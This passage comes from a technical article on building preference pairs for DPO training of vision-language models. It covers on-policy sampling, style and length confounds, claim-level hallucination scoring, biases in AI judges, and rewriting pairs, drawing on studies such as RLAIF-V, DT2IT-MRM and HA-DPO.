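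Their argument starts from DPO's best solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. If that probability is zero, the product is zero for any finite reward, so the model can never learn to produce the response. Real models don't assign a probability of exactly zero, but the obstacle can still be large. Suppose a description has 100 tokens, and the reference model gives each token of its own typical description a probability of 70%. The whole text then has a probability of $0.7^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. If a human description of the same length gets only 40% per token, its probability is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the human text needs a reward lead of

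$$0.1 \times 100 \times \ln(0.7/0.4) \approx 5.6$$

to become as likely as the model's own. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead means winning 99.6% of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also argue that an early training update can raise the log-probability of an improbable chosen response by a large amount. DPO then treats the pair as solved and shrinks its weight towards zero, even though the response is still far too improbable for the model to generate. They conclude that DPO can hardly learn from such responses.

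The two explanations overlap because, when only one answer in a pair is off-policy, its improbability is itself a cue to the label. When both answers are equally off-policy, the pair has no authorship cue, but the obstacle that Yang and colleagues describe remains. An experiment would distinguish the two explanations by drawing both answers from one outside model, using the same prompts and judge, and comparing the result with training on answers sampled from the model being trained.

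Yu and colleagues came close to this in another part of the RLAIF-V paper. They trained four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B, on pairs from the first training round of OmniLMM, a 12B model that had generated both answers in each pair and labelled them. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM. So pairs sampled from one model can work well for training a different one, which counts against a strict version of the on-policy account. But the test didn't include an otherwise identical set generated by LLaVA 1.5 7B, so it doesn't show how much using another model's answers reduced the benefit.

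*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, by Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), tests how easily a model can tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The paper's method, CSR, trains a model on its own best and worst answers, scored by a mix of the model's own probabilities and a measure of how well the text fits the image. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues used 500 samples from LLaVA 1.5 7B to compare two kinds of rejected answer, the model's own lowest-scoring answers and versions of the chosen answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. GPT-4 was instructed to keep the format and order. Judging by the probabilities LLaVA assigned, its own rejected answers were harder to tell apart from the chosen ones than GPT-4's were.

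Zhou and colleagues say that this "partially supports" the idea that outside edits make less effective training data. The support is only partial because they compared probabilities and didn't train a model on each kind of pair. A low probability can also have a cause other than style. If GPT-4 changes "four planes" to "seven planes" and LLaVA can count the planes, LLaVA should give the edited sentence a low probability because the number is wrong.

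Yang and colleagues tested their account with a training experiment. Their method, OPA-DPO, has GPT-4V make minimal corrections to a model's answers, fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, and then runs DPO. The fine-tuning makes the chosen texts more probable without changing the pairs, so any style difference between chosen and rejected texts remains. With LLaVA 1.5 13B and 4,800 training examples, adding the fine-tuning step gave clearly better results than DPO alone. This is evidence that probability under the model matters in its own right, but it isn't conclusive, because imitating correct answers can reduce hallucination even without DPO. Making the chosen text less surprising also weakens the cue that DPO could exploit.

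The most detailed comparison comes from text-only models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from several sources, with 10,000 prompts per experiment. The sources fall into three groups:

- The model in training wrote both answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several draws.
- The chosen answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from an existing data set in which people had preferred it, and the model in training wrote the rejected one.
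- A pool of 6 or 11 models wrote candidates, and a reward model picked the best and worst from the whole pool.

The source of the responses made little difference on general benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, averaged 0.58 both when the chosen and rejected answers were its own and when the chosen ones came from GPT-4o. To measure safety, Wang and colleagues counted how often responses to harmful requests received the most harmful grade. Models trained on their own answers were the safest, those trained on the pools came second, and those trained on direct pairings with an outside source were the least safe.

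Pooling answers from six models produced safer models than direct pairing did, even though less of the text was probably on-policy. If every member of the pool supplied an equal share of the selected answers, only about a sixth of the text would be on-policy, compared with half in direct pairing, where the model in training writes every rejected answer. This favours the view that the harm comes mainly from a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. Other results also support this view. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, the training loss fell to almost zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin.

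This comparison calls for some caution. Some of the direct pairings assumed that the outside answer was better, so wrong labels may account for part of the damage. The on-policy account could also still hold if the chosen answer matters most, since the chosen answer in direct pairing is never on-policy. The comparison also doesn't include pairs in which the same outside model wrote both answers.

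The evidence suggests that both mechanisms are real. The pool results and the OmniLMM transfer are hard to explain without style or authorship, and OPA-DPO and the original RLHF-V pairs are hard to explain without distance from the model. The distinction matters little in practice to developers who train a model on its own samples, because doing so addresses both. It matters more to those who want to reuse a pair set with a different model.

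### One author per prompt, many authors per set

For each prompt, DT2IT-MRM, the 2026 pipeline by Zhang and colleagues, picks one model at random and samples all $K$ responses from it, using a high temperature to make them more varied. The pool consists of GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of InternVL3.5. The pipeline uses several models because a reward model has to score text from many sources, so training it on a single model's answers would be too narrow.

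GPT-5-chat may well write better answers than the 7B Qwen model, but their answers are never paired, so recognising which model wrote an answer doesn't help a reward model predict the label. The reward model still trains on prose from six models. In a mixed pool like VLFeedback's, the differences in style between models would also help predict the label.

It is unclear how much sampling a prompt's candidate responses from the same model helps, because every version in the ablation does this. Overall accuracy on three reward-model benchmarks rises from 76.1% to 78.7% as the ablation adds the later steps of the pipeline.

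Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on other pair sets and compared them with models trained on equally large samples of their own data. Their models scored 78.5% against 73.2% for RLAIF-V's pairs, and 78.9% against 72.7% for VLFeedback's. RLAIF-V also uses same-model sampling, yet its lead over the mixed-author VLFeedback is only half a point, though VLFeedback had almost four times as many pairs. Most of DT2IT-MRM's advantage over RLAIF-V must therefore come from something else, such as the stronger judge or the broader range of prompts.

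### When all the draws are good, or all are bad

The main cost of same-model sampling is that it often produces nothing to compare. Suppose each draw is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ draws include at least one good answer and one bad one is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With four draws, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong response is 87.5% for a prompt that the model gets right half the time, but only 18.5% for one that it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. Going from 4 draws to 16 raises the 18.5% to 56%, but takes four times as much sampling. The pairs therefore come mostly from prompts of medium difficulty.

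Long answers ease the problem somewhat, because RLAIF-V needs only a difference in the number of false claims, but a chosen answer with three errors can then beat a rejected one with four. Yang and colleagues point out that a hallucination that appears in both answers goes uncorrected. If LLaVA reports seven planes with every seed, no pair will teach it that there are four. The model's consistent mistakes drop out of the comparison just as its consistent habits of style do. Yang and colleagues think this is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds. They report lower hallucination rates on AMBER and Object HalBench with 4,800 training examples than the previous best method reached with 16,000.

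The two responses in a pair can also get closer in reward as training goes on. In CSR, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 0.033 in the first round to about 0.026 in the next four. Zhou and colleagues think the model learns more from harder pairs. That may be true, but the benchmark gains also shrank over the rounds.

One option is to discard prompts that don't yield a useful pair. For its helpfulness data, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes keeping a prompt only if the best of the four answers scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. Both answers still come from the same model, so this filter keeps the benefits of same-model sampling. However, it also removes the prompts on which the model always fails, where it has the most to learn.

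DT2IT-MRM tries to keep these prompts instead. If all $K$ answers score badly, a randomly chosen proprietary model writes a better one using the reference answer. If all of them score well, the pipeline adds noise to the image and has the original model answer again, to try to get worse answers. In the ablation, this step increased the number of pairs from 355,000 to 405,000 and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9%. Some of that gain may come from the additional data.

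The first remedy reintroduces a confound, because the added answer comes from a different model than the answers it beats. Rotating among proprietary models doesn't fully solve this, since they may share traits that the smaller open models lack. The added answer may also repeat wording from the reference.

The proprietary style can be a harmful cue even though this step adds only about 12% of the pairs. In the other pairs, the same model wrote both answers, so either both have the style or neither does, and relying on it carries no penalty on average. When only one answer has the style, that answer is nearly always the preferred one. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning the cue, and the data contains almost no counterexamples. One way to supply them would be to have the same proprietary models write some of the rejected answers as well.

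The second remedy is safer, since the same model writes both answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues' claim that it avoids text style bias seems a little too strong, because the two answers now come from different inputs, so equal expected style is no longer guaranteed. A model that gets a noisy photo may hedge more, give fewer details or mention that the picture is grainy. Any of these would identify the rejected answer without the image. This is more likely with heavy noise. With mild noise, the model may misread a number on a chart and otherwise write as usual, which is the ideal outcome.

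### Varying the prompt instead of the seed

Rewording the request is another way to get more varied candidates. *Decompose and Leverage Preferences from Expert Models for Improving Trustworthiness of MLLMs* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DecompGen, a method that requests a detailed description of each image with eight different instructions and pools the answers. Specialised models, such as an object detector and a text reader, then check the claims, and DecompGen forms pairs from the pool by score. This gave 52,000 pairs for 16,000 images.

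In such a pool, differences in the instruction can create a style confound, just as differences between models can in a mixed-model pool. Suppose one wording tends to produce long, cautious answers and another produces short, confident ones. If the answers to the first wording contain more errors on average, length and caution will predict the label across the whole set. RLAIF-V rules this out before labelling by using a fixed prompt, while DecompGen's varied prompts leave it possible.

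This probably doesn't do much damage in practice. After training on these pairs, LLaVA 1.5 7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.7% to 10.3%, close to the 8.5% that Cao and colleagues list for RLAIF-V. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 7.8%, while the Cover score fell only from 51.8% to 51.2%. A model that had mainly learned to write less would probably have lost more coverage. All eight instructions ask for a detailed description, which may keep the styles fairly close. But the two methods also use different images, judges and training settings, so the results don't isolate the effect of the prompts.

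*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of models that both interpret and produce images, still varies the prompts. It built 1,300 pairs by having Janus-Pro-7B answer each question twice under different settings, such as the instruction's wording and the temperature. It scored each answer by its overlap with the objects, attributes and relations in human captions. This combination of sampling and scoring looks riskier than DecompGen's, because a wording that elicits longer answers will tend to produce more matches, and the study's length penalty applies only to answers of fewer than 10 tokens.

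Developers can keep the variety without this risk by varying the wording only between images. DT2IT-MRM's approach to authors also works for instructions. Developers can pick one of the eight wordings at random for each image and use it to draw every candidate for that image. The set still covers all eight wordings, but the wording can no longer distinguish the two answers in a pair.

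## Scoring and selecting pairs without bringing style back

Sampling every candidate from the same model balances their style, but choosing pairs by a score brings back any style difference that correlates with the score.

The size of the imbalance depends on how the developer picks the pairs. Suppose that for a given prompt the score and the word count both follow a bell curve, with correlation $\rho$ between them, and that word counts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average length gap between chosen and rejected responses is then

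$$\mathbb{E}[\text{len}(y_w) - \text{len}(y_l)] = \rho\,\sigma\,d$$

where $d$ is the average gap between the two scores, in standard deviations of the score. For two random draws, $d$ is 1.13. For the best and worst of ten draws, it is 3.08. With $\rho = -0.3$ and $\sigma = 20$ words, chosen responses average about 7 words shorter in random pairs and about 18 words shorter in best-against-worst pairs. Pairing the extremes, as CSR does, gives clearer differences in quality, but it widens the style gap by the same factor.

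### Counting false claims

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues try to keep style out of the score by checking one fact at a time:

1. A language model splits the response into atomic claims, which are self-contained statements of a single fact. It leaves out opinions and subjective remarks.
2. The language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
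3. A multimodal model, the labeller, answers each question about the image. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" are $p_{yes}$ and $p_{no}$.
4. A claim counts as rejected if $p_{no} > p_{yes}$.
5. The response's score is $S = -n_{rej}$, where $n_{rej}$ is the number of rejected claims.

The wrong answer about the four planes would give three questions: whether there are seven planes, whether they are in the sky, and whether each leaves a white trail. If only the count is wrong, the answer scores −1. The short correct answer makes one claim and scores 0, so it becomes the chosen response.

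This is practical with open models. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to do the splitting and rewriting, using 2,000 examples of each task from the 70B version. They used LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labeller for LLaVA 1.5 7B.

The labeller never gets the whole response, so it can't reward bullets, a confident tone or an elegant opening. Hedging is a smaller problem than the number of claims, but it could still affect the score because the splitting model is instructed to exclude opinions. If the model drops "the planes appear to be leaving trails" as an impression, false claims worded that way go unpenalised, which favours hedged responses.

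### Five claims against ten

Suppose one response makes 5 claims and another makes 10, and each claim is false with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Both responses are equally accurate per claim. Let $X$ be the number of false claims in the short response and $Y$ the number in the long one. The short response wins if $X < Y$:

$$P(X < Y) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} P(X = k)\,P(Y > k)$$

| False claims $k$ | $P(X=k)$ | $P(Y=k)$ | $P(Y>k)$ | $P(X=k)\,P(Y>k)$ |
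|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.107 | 0.893 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.268 | 0.624 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.302 | 0.322 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.006 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.007 | 0.115 | – | under 0.001 |

The last column adds up to 0.621. Multiplying the two middle probabilities row by row and adding them gives a 0.218 chance of a tie, which leaves 0.162 for the long response. RLAIF-V makes no pair from a tie, so the short response wins

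$$\frac{0.621}{0.621 + 0.162} \approx 79\%$$

of the pairs that remain. If the whole set looked like this, a reward function that knew only which response was shorter would minimise its loss by giving the shorter one a lead of about 1.3.

These labels are defensible if the goal is to have as few false statements as possible, since the short response averages one false claim and the long one averages two. But the long response also averages eight true claims, against four for the short one. Although the number of claims is technically content, not style, a model can identify the response with fewer claims without using the image, so it can fit most of these labels by learning to make fewer claims.

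One fix is to score by error rate, the share of claims that are false. In the same example, the short response then wins 43% of pairs, the long one wins 39%, and 18% are ties. The short response's win rate among untied pairs falls to 52%, close to balanced.

However, padding a response with safe claims lowers its error rate. If one of five claims is false, the rate is 20%. Adding five true claims, such as that the planes have wings, cuts it to 10% without removing the false claim. So this score can favour responses full of obvious statements. It is also erratic for short responses, since a response with one claim can only score 0% or 100%.

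Yu and colleagues compare the two scores in the supplementary material for RLAIF-V. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built from counts and 83.3% of those built from error rates. After training, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.3% with counts and 27.1% with error rates. Counting's advantage may be smaller than this gap suggests, because a model that has learned to claim less would also do well on Object HalBench. On AMBER's yes/no questions, where saying less doesn't help, accuracy was much closer, at 79.9% with counts and 78.1% with error rates.

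### Evening out the length

After scoring, RLAIF-V's length filter drops pairs with very short chosen responses until the average gap is under one word.

Length can still predict the label when the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses is zero. Suppose the chosen response is 5 words shorter in 80 pairs and 20 words longer in the other 20. The average difference is zero, but picking the shorter response is right 80% of the time. Dropping the shortest chosen responses pushes a set toward this pattern, because it removes pairs where the chosen response is much shorter and keeps those where it is slightly shorter. A zero average can also hide opposite biases in different kinds of prompt. If shorter responses win for descriptions and longer ones win for factual questions, the model can learn both rules because the prompt is part of its input.

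The filter also removes useful data. It might remove pairs like the one about the four planes, which has an 8-word correct answer. Pairing only responses with similar numbers of claims would address the cause more directly but would leave fewer pairs.

RLAIF-V's cap of two random pairs per prompt also limits repetition. Ten candidates with ten different scores would otherwise give 45 pairs, and the best candidate would be the chosen response in nine of them, so any quirk in its wording would appear nine times. Yu and colleagues introduced the cap to reduce training compute and report only a minor loss of performance. Picking at random also avoids the larger style gap that comes from pairing the best candidate with the worst.

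Another experiment in the RLAIF-V paper shows that a small change in a score can reverse its length bias. A model trained with DPO can serve as a reward model because the DPO loss defines a reward in terms of the model's probabilities.

That reward is a sum over tokens, so if the typical token contributes slightly less than zero, longer responses tend to score lower. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from LLaVA 1.5 7B and used the trained 12B model to select the best. The selected responses were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. When they divided the reward by the number of tokens, the selected responses were 3.9 words longer. They describe this as an effective fix for the bias towards short responses, but although it halved the size of the shift, it also reversed its direction.

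### Claim scores against one overall score

Yu and colleagues tested whether splitting responses into claims is worth the effort by replacing it with a single long prompt that asked the labeller to grade each whole response. They also tried a smaller labeller and trained on an equal amount of VLFeedback data, which GPT-4V had labelled. The last row shows the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B before preference training.

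| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Object HalBench, response level (lower is better) | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim scoring, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5 |
| Claim scoring, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2 |
| One overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5 |
| VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8 |
| No preference training | – | 54.5% | 73.5 |

The model learned almost nothing from the pairs with overall scores, even though both responses in each pair came from the same model. So same-model sampling doesn't help much if the labels are poor.

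The labels may have been even worse than a 66.7% agreement rate would normally mean, because Yu and colleagues count ties as agreement. They only require the evaluator to rate the chosen response at least as good as the rejected one. If a third of the pairs were ties, choosing at random would also give 66.7% agreement on average. The sample may also have been small, since all of RLAIF-V's own agreement figures are multiples of one thirtieth.

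The two scoring methods also differ in what the labeller measures. The overall score covers helpfulness as well as trustworthiness, while claim scoring only counts errors. Part of the gain may therefore come from scoring only errors, which are also what Object HalBench tests for.

VLFeedback's labels agreed with human judgments almost as often as RLAIF-V's, but the model trained on them hallucinated almost twice as often as the one trained on RLAIF-V's. Accurate labels evidently aren't enough, and the gap could arise because different models wrote VLFeedback's responses or because its labels also reward helpfulness.

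### What judges reward in a whole response

Most pipelines still use a judge that reads whole responses, so its biases matter. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, find that multimodal judges favour the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more explanations, facts or examples beyond a minimal reply. They used GPT-4o, without giving it the image, to label the more informative answer in each pair, then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer.

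As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when the more informative answer was better, but on only 26.3% when it was worse. A developer who used these verdicts as labels would mislabel about three quarters of the pairs in the second group, always in favor of the more informative answer. Some of the gap may come from difficulty, because errors in a detailed answer can be hard to spot. But when Zou and colleagues asked the judges the original question, the judges often answered it correctly and then still picked the response that contradicted their answer.

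Length explains only part of this bias. In a version of the benchmark with answers of nearly equal length, the gap between the two groups fell from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If such a judge supplied the labels, a filter like RLAIF-V's would therefore leave much of the bias in place. Informativeness is mostly content, and people value it, but these judges mostly credit added claims without checking them. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by one percentage point, from 66.5% to 65.5%.

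Newer judges differ a lot in how much they use the image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models rate responses from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the ratings fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings fell by 91% of the maximum, Claude Opus 4.5's by 68% and GPT-5.1's by only 19%. With an unrelated image instead, they fell by 96%, 96% and 30%. All three models were released in late 2025, so the choice of judge mattered more than its release date.

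GPT-5.2 shows the same split between long and short answers that the MM-RLHF project found with GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company. In tests by Zhang and colleagues for DT2IT-MRM, GPT-5.2 picked the human favourite in 92% of pairs on questions with long answers and 56% on questions with short ones. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 91% of pairs on both, so not every model has this weakness. Each group has only a few dozen pairs.

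Formatting can matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave text-only judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bold text. On a scale where zero means no preference, four of the five judges favored markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. Two people who checked 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas those four judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. These were text tasks, but the same bias could easily carry over to judging answers about images.

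Judge models also tend to favor length even more than people do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests models that hold spoken conversations, judge models had a length bias of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that a judge gave higher scores to longer critiques of multimodal answers, though it notes that longer critiques often contain fuller reasoning.

Length bias is easier to isolate in ties. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for text judges, examined comparisons that people called a tie but the judge did not. The judges picked the longer response in 68.7% of these cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured long responses slightly less than people did, so correcting every judge by the same amount would be a mistake.

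A judge's stylistic preferences can pass into the model trained on its labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares text models trained with DPO on two sets of labels. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses for one set, while the other set always marked the larger model's response as preferred. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer.

Developers can test a judge for length bias before using it. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes pairs with a short, correct chain of reasoning and a long, wrong one, as well as pairs with the lengths reversed. Both kinds matter because a judge that always picks the shorter response would get a perfect score on the first kind. The hardest pairs contain a correct answer with no explanation and a long, persuasive explanation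 that is wrong.

### Reference answers

One way to make a judge less dependent on appearance is to tell it what the right answer is. DT2IT-MRM takes its prompts from fine-tuning data that already includes a reference answer for each prompt. GPT-5.2, the judge, gets the reference along with the candidates. It writes its own answer, decides how much weight each of six criteria deserves, analyses the candidates and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The candidate's overall score is the weighted average

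$$S_i = \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_i^m s_i^m$$

where $s_i^m$ is candidate $i$'s score on criterion $m$, and $w_i^m$ is the weight.

The reference puts the key facts about the image into text, which should help a judge that makes poor use of images. Yu and colleagues took a similar approach in their benchmark, RefoMB. They found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many, so they used GPT-4 without images as the judge and gave it a human-checked description of each image, averaging 706 words. People agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench, which gives its judge less information about the image. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the fuller descriptions may not account for the whole difference.

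A short reference can also make a judge too strict. Zou and colleagues had judges write their own reference answers before comparing the candidates. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on pairs where that answer was right, because the judge rejected true details that the reference didn't mention. Overall accuracy fell slightly for GPT-4o and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

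BIRCH has the judge correct the errors in both candidates and merge the results into one reference that covers every detail either candidate mentions. It raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. In a test with another judge, it roughly doubled the computing time. When the more informative answer was wrong, GPT-4o with BIRCH still picked the correct answer only 45.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

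The judge in these experiments wrote its own references. DT2IT-MRM takes its references from existing data, so they should contain fewer errors. But they could still introduce a style cue if GPT-5.2 gives higher scores to candidates worded like the reference. Style can also affect scores on three of the six criteria, because completeness can reward length, and language quality and creativity are partly about wording. The other three are accuracy, helpfulness and ethics.

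### Scoring together and separately

A judge that scores several responses in one prompt can be swayed by their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore have GPT-5.2 score the candidates twice. In listwise scoring, it gets all the candidates for a prompt together. In pointwise scoring, it gets them one at a time, so there is no order to affect the result. With $S^l$ for the listwise score and $S^p$ for the pointwise score, response $i$ beats response $j$ only if

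$$S_i^l > S_j^l \quad \text{and} \quad S_i^p > S_j^p$$

The pipeline discards pairs on which the two scores disagree.

Order bias is more serious for some judges and tasks than for others. *Judging the Judges* found almost none, at most 0.04 on the scale where markdown reached 0.76. *PRIMEAPE* showed its judges each pair in both orders. In every language and for every criterion, they favoured the first position, choosing it both times in roughly 12% to 19% of comparisons and the second position both times in 2% to 9%. Order can also distort evaluations of the judges themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original test of R1-Reward, a multimodal reward model, always put the preferred response first, so a judge that always picked the first response would have scored perfectly.

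The ablation in the DT2IT-MRM paper adds the steps one at a time and trains a reward model on each version of the data:

| Pipeline | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise scoring | 355,000 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| + more varied candidates | 405,000 | 75.6% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| + pointwise scoring | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

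Pointwise scoring gives the larger gain even though it removes 17% of the pairs, so the gain can't come from extra data. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to less order bias and fewer unreliable pairs. Both explanations are plausible, but the ablation doesn't separate them, because any second round of scoring would remove some random errors. Scoring the list again in the same order would be a useful comparison, since it would reduce random error but keep the order bias.

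The rule does little to counter a judge's style bias, which affects both scores. It could even strengthen a style confound. Suppose two responses are equally accurate and only one uses bullets. The judge adds 1 point for bullets in both kinds of scoring, and in listwise scoring it also adds 2 points for whichever response comes first. With listwise scoring alone, the first response always wins. If the order is random, the bulleted response wins half the time, so bullets don't predict the label.

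The agreement rule drops pairs with the plain response first, because their two verdicts conflict, and keeps pairs with the bulleted response first, because both verdicts favor bullets. The bulleted response is therefore the chosen one in every remaining pair. The numbers are invented, and responses from one model differ less in layout than responses from several, but the example shows why agreement between two scores from the same judge is weak evidence that style played no part. A second judge with different style preferences, or claim scoring for one of the two scores, would be a better check.

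### When the bias repeats every round

Sampling new pairs from the latest model in every round keeps them on-policy, but it also lets a small bias in the score build up. DPO's optimal solution multiplies the odds of a feature by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the feature's reward lead. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.069 doubles the odds, even though a feature with that lead wins only 51.7% of the pairs in which just one response has it.

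If a feature starts in 10% of responses and its odds double every round, it appears in 18% after one round, then 31%, 47% and 64%. Real training stops short of the best solution, so the growth would normally be slower. But if each round uses the latest model as its reference, the penalty for drifting only limits the change within that round. Once nearly every response has the feature, few pairs differ in it, so the data can do little to reverse its growth.

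Text-only experiments show a drift of this kind. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO on 10,000 pairs, then ran four more rounds with 5,000 new prompts each. The model being trained wrote both responses in every pair. Its responses averaged 1,409 characters before these rounds. They grew to 1,709 when an external reward model judged the pairs, and to 2,412, an increase of 71%, when the model's own DPO reward supplied the labels.

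Both methods also changed features other than length. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o name the most prominent feature of each response, from a list that included clarity, conciseness and vividness, and under both methods the mix of features moved away from the initial model's. Models trained with either method also got worse at recognising which of two responses was more honest and which was more harmless.

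Penalising length had little effect. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average response from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, and adding one to the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. The paper's method, PFP, is meant to keep the mix of features constant instead. It assigns each new prompt a set of preferred features, in the proportions found in the original human data, and writes them into the instructions the model receives. Responses then averaged 1,187 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 15.2%, compared with 13.1% for the version with the external reward model. PFP started from a model with shorter responses, averaging 1,135 characters, but these grew by only 5%.

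The results may not fully carry over to RLAIF-V, because its score counts errors, which would tend to shorten responses, and its filter counteracts that tendency. Other habits could still build up. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe a language model's internal activity in words, ran up to six rounds of DPO. Accuracy improved less with each round while repetition within the outputs kept growing, so the paper selects a checkpoint by validation performance instead of using the last one. This is a sensible precaution for multimodal models too, provided the validation measure doesn't share the judge's biases. If the same judge scores both the pairs and the validation responses, longer or more heavily formatted text will look like progress.

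## Matching style by rewriting and by small edits

Same-model sampling balances style across a whole set, but the two texts in any one pair can still differ a lot in style. Other methods make the texts in each pair alike, either by having one model rewrite both or by making small edits to one to produce the other. Developers can then choose which error a pair corrects, so they can build a pair about counting even for a photo where the model miscounts with every seed. But at least some of the text no longer comes from the model being trained.

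### Rewriting both answers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, introduced an early method of this kind, HA-DPO. They used 2,000 photos from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have described many regions of each photo:

1. The multimodal model describes a photo in detail.
2. GPT-4 compares each sentence with the human region descriptions and replaces the sentences it judges to be hallucinated.
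3. GPT-4 rewrites the corrected description in three versions, with instructions to keep every detail and add none. It then does the same with the original description.

The rewritten corrections became the chosen answers and the rewritten originals became the rejected ones, with 6,000 of each. GPT-4 also turned descriptions into questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, which added about 10,000 pairs.

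After the second step, only the corrected description contains sentences by GPT-4, so DPO could learn to prefer GPT-4's prose. The last step addresses this by having GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions, so that its phrasing no longer identifies the chosen answer.

Rewriting doesn't guarantee equal length, though. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model describes a group of skiers in 82 words, and GPT-4's corrected version has 67. GPT-4's first rewrite of the original has 83 words, while its first rewrite of the correction has only 38. The correction mentioned the skiers' equipment twice, and GPT-4 merged the repetitions. When rewriting the original, it kept all the scenery and added that the skiers "joyfully descend". The chosen answer is therefore easier to identify by its shorter length after rewriting than before. Setting a target length would help, but GPT-4 would then have to pad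 one text or drop claims from the other.

The same example also has a labelling problem. GPT-4 rejects a sentence about snow on the slope and trees in the background because no region description mentions them, although the corrected text also refers to a snowy slope. The missing mention of trees doesn't show that there are none in the image. When Zhao and colleagues checked about 250 sentences for their benchmark, GPT-4's judgements were right 88.3% of the time with the Visual Genome annotations alone, and 95.8% of the time after they added facts by hand. They didn't add such facts for the training pairs, so some of the "hallucinations" in those pairs are probably true.

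### Fluency with and without rewriting

To test the effect of the last step, rewriting, Zhao and colleagues first compared how probable the chosen and rejected texts were under the model. The two distributions were clearly separate without the rewriting and largely overlapped after it.

They then trained MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, on both versions of the data and measured how much it repeated itself. Their fluency score is the number of distinct word sequences of a given length, divided by the total number of such sequences. For example, "four planes four planes four planes" contains five two-word sequences but only two distinct ones, so its two-word score is 40%. These are the scores for four-word sequences, with several values of $\beta$, which sets how strongly DPO ties the model to its starting point:

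| $\beta$ | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

The untrained model scored 98.0%. With a weak tie and no rewriting, the model degenerated until it repeated the same word or sentence. With the strongest tie, rewriting made little difference, presumably because the model couldn't change enough to get much worse.

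This result also suggests that the collapse came from the mismatch in style between chosen and rejected answers, rather than from their distance from the model's own style. Rewriting moves the rejected answers further from MiniGPT-4's style, so both answers in each pair are off-policy. If distance alone caused the collapse, rewriting should have made it worse, but it made training far more stable.

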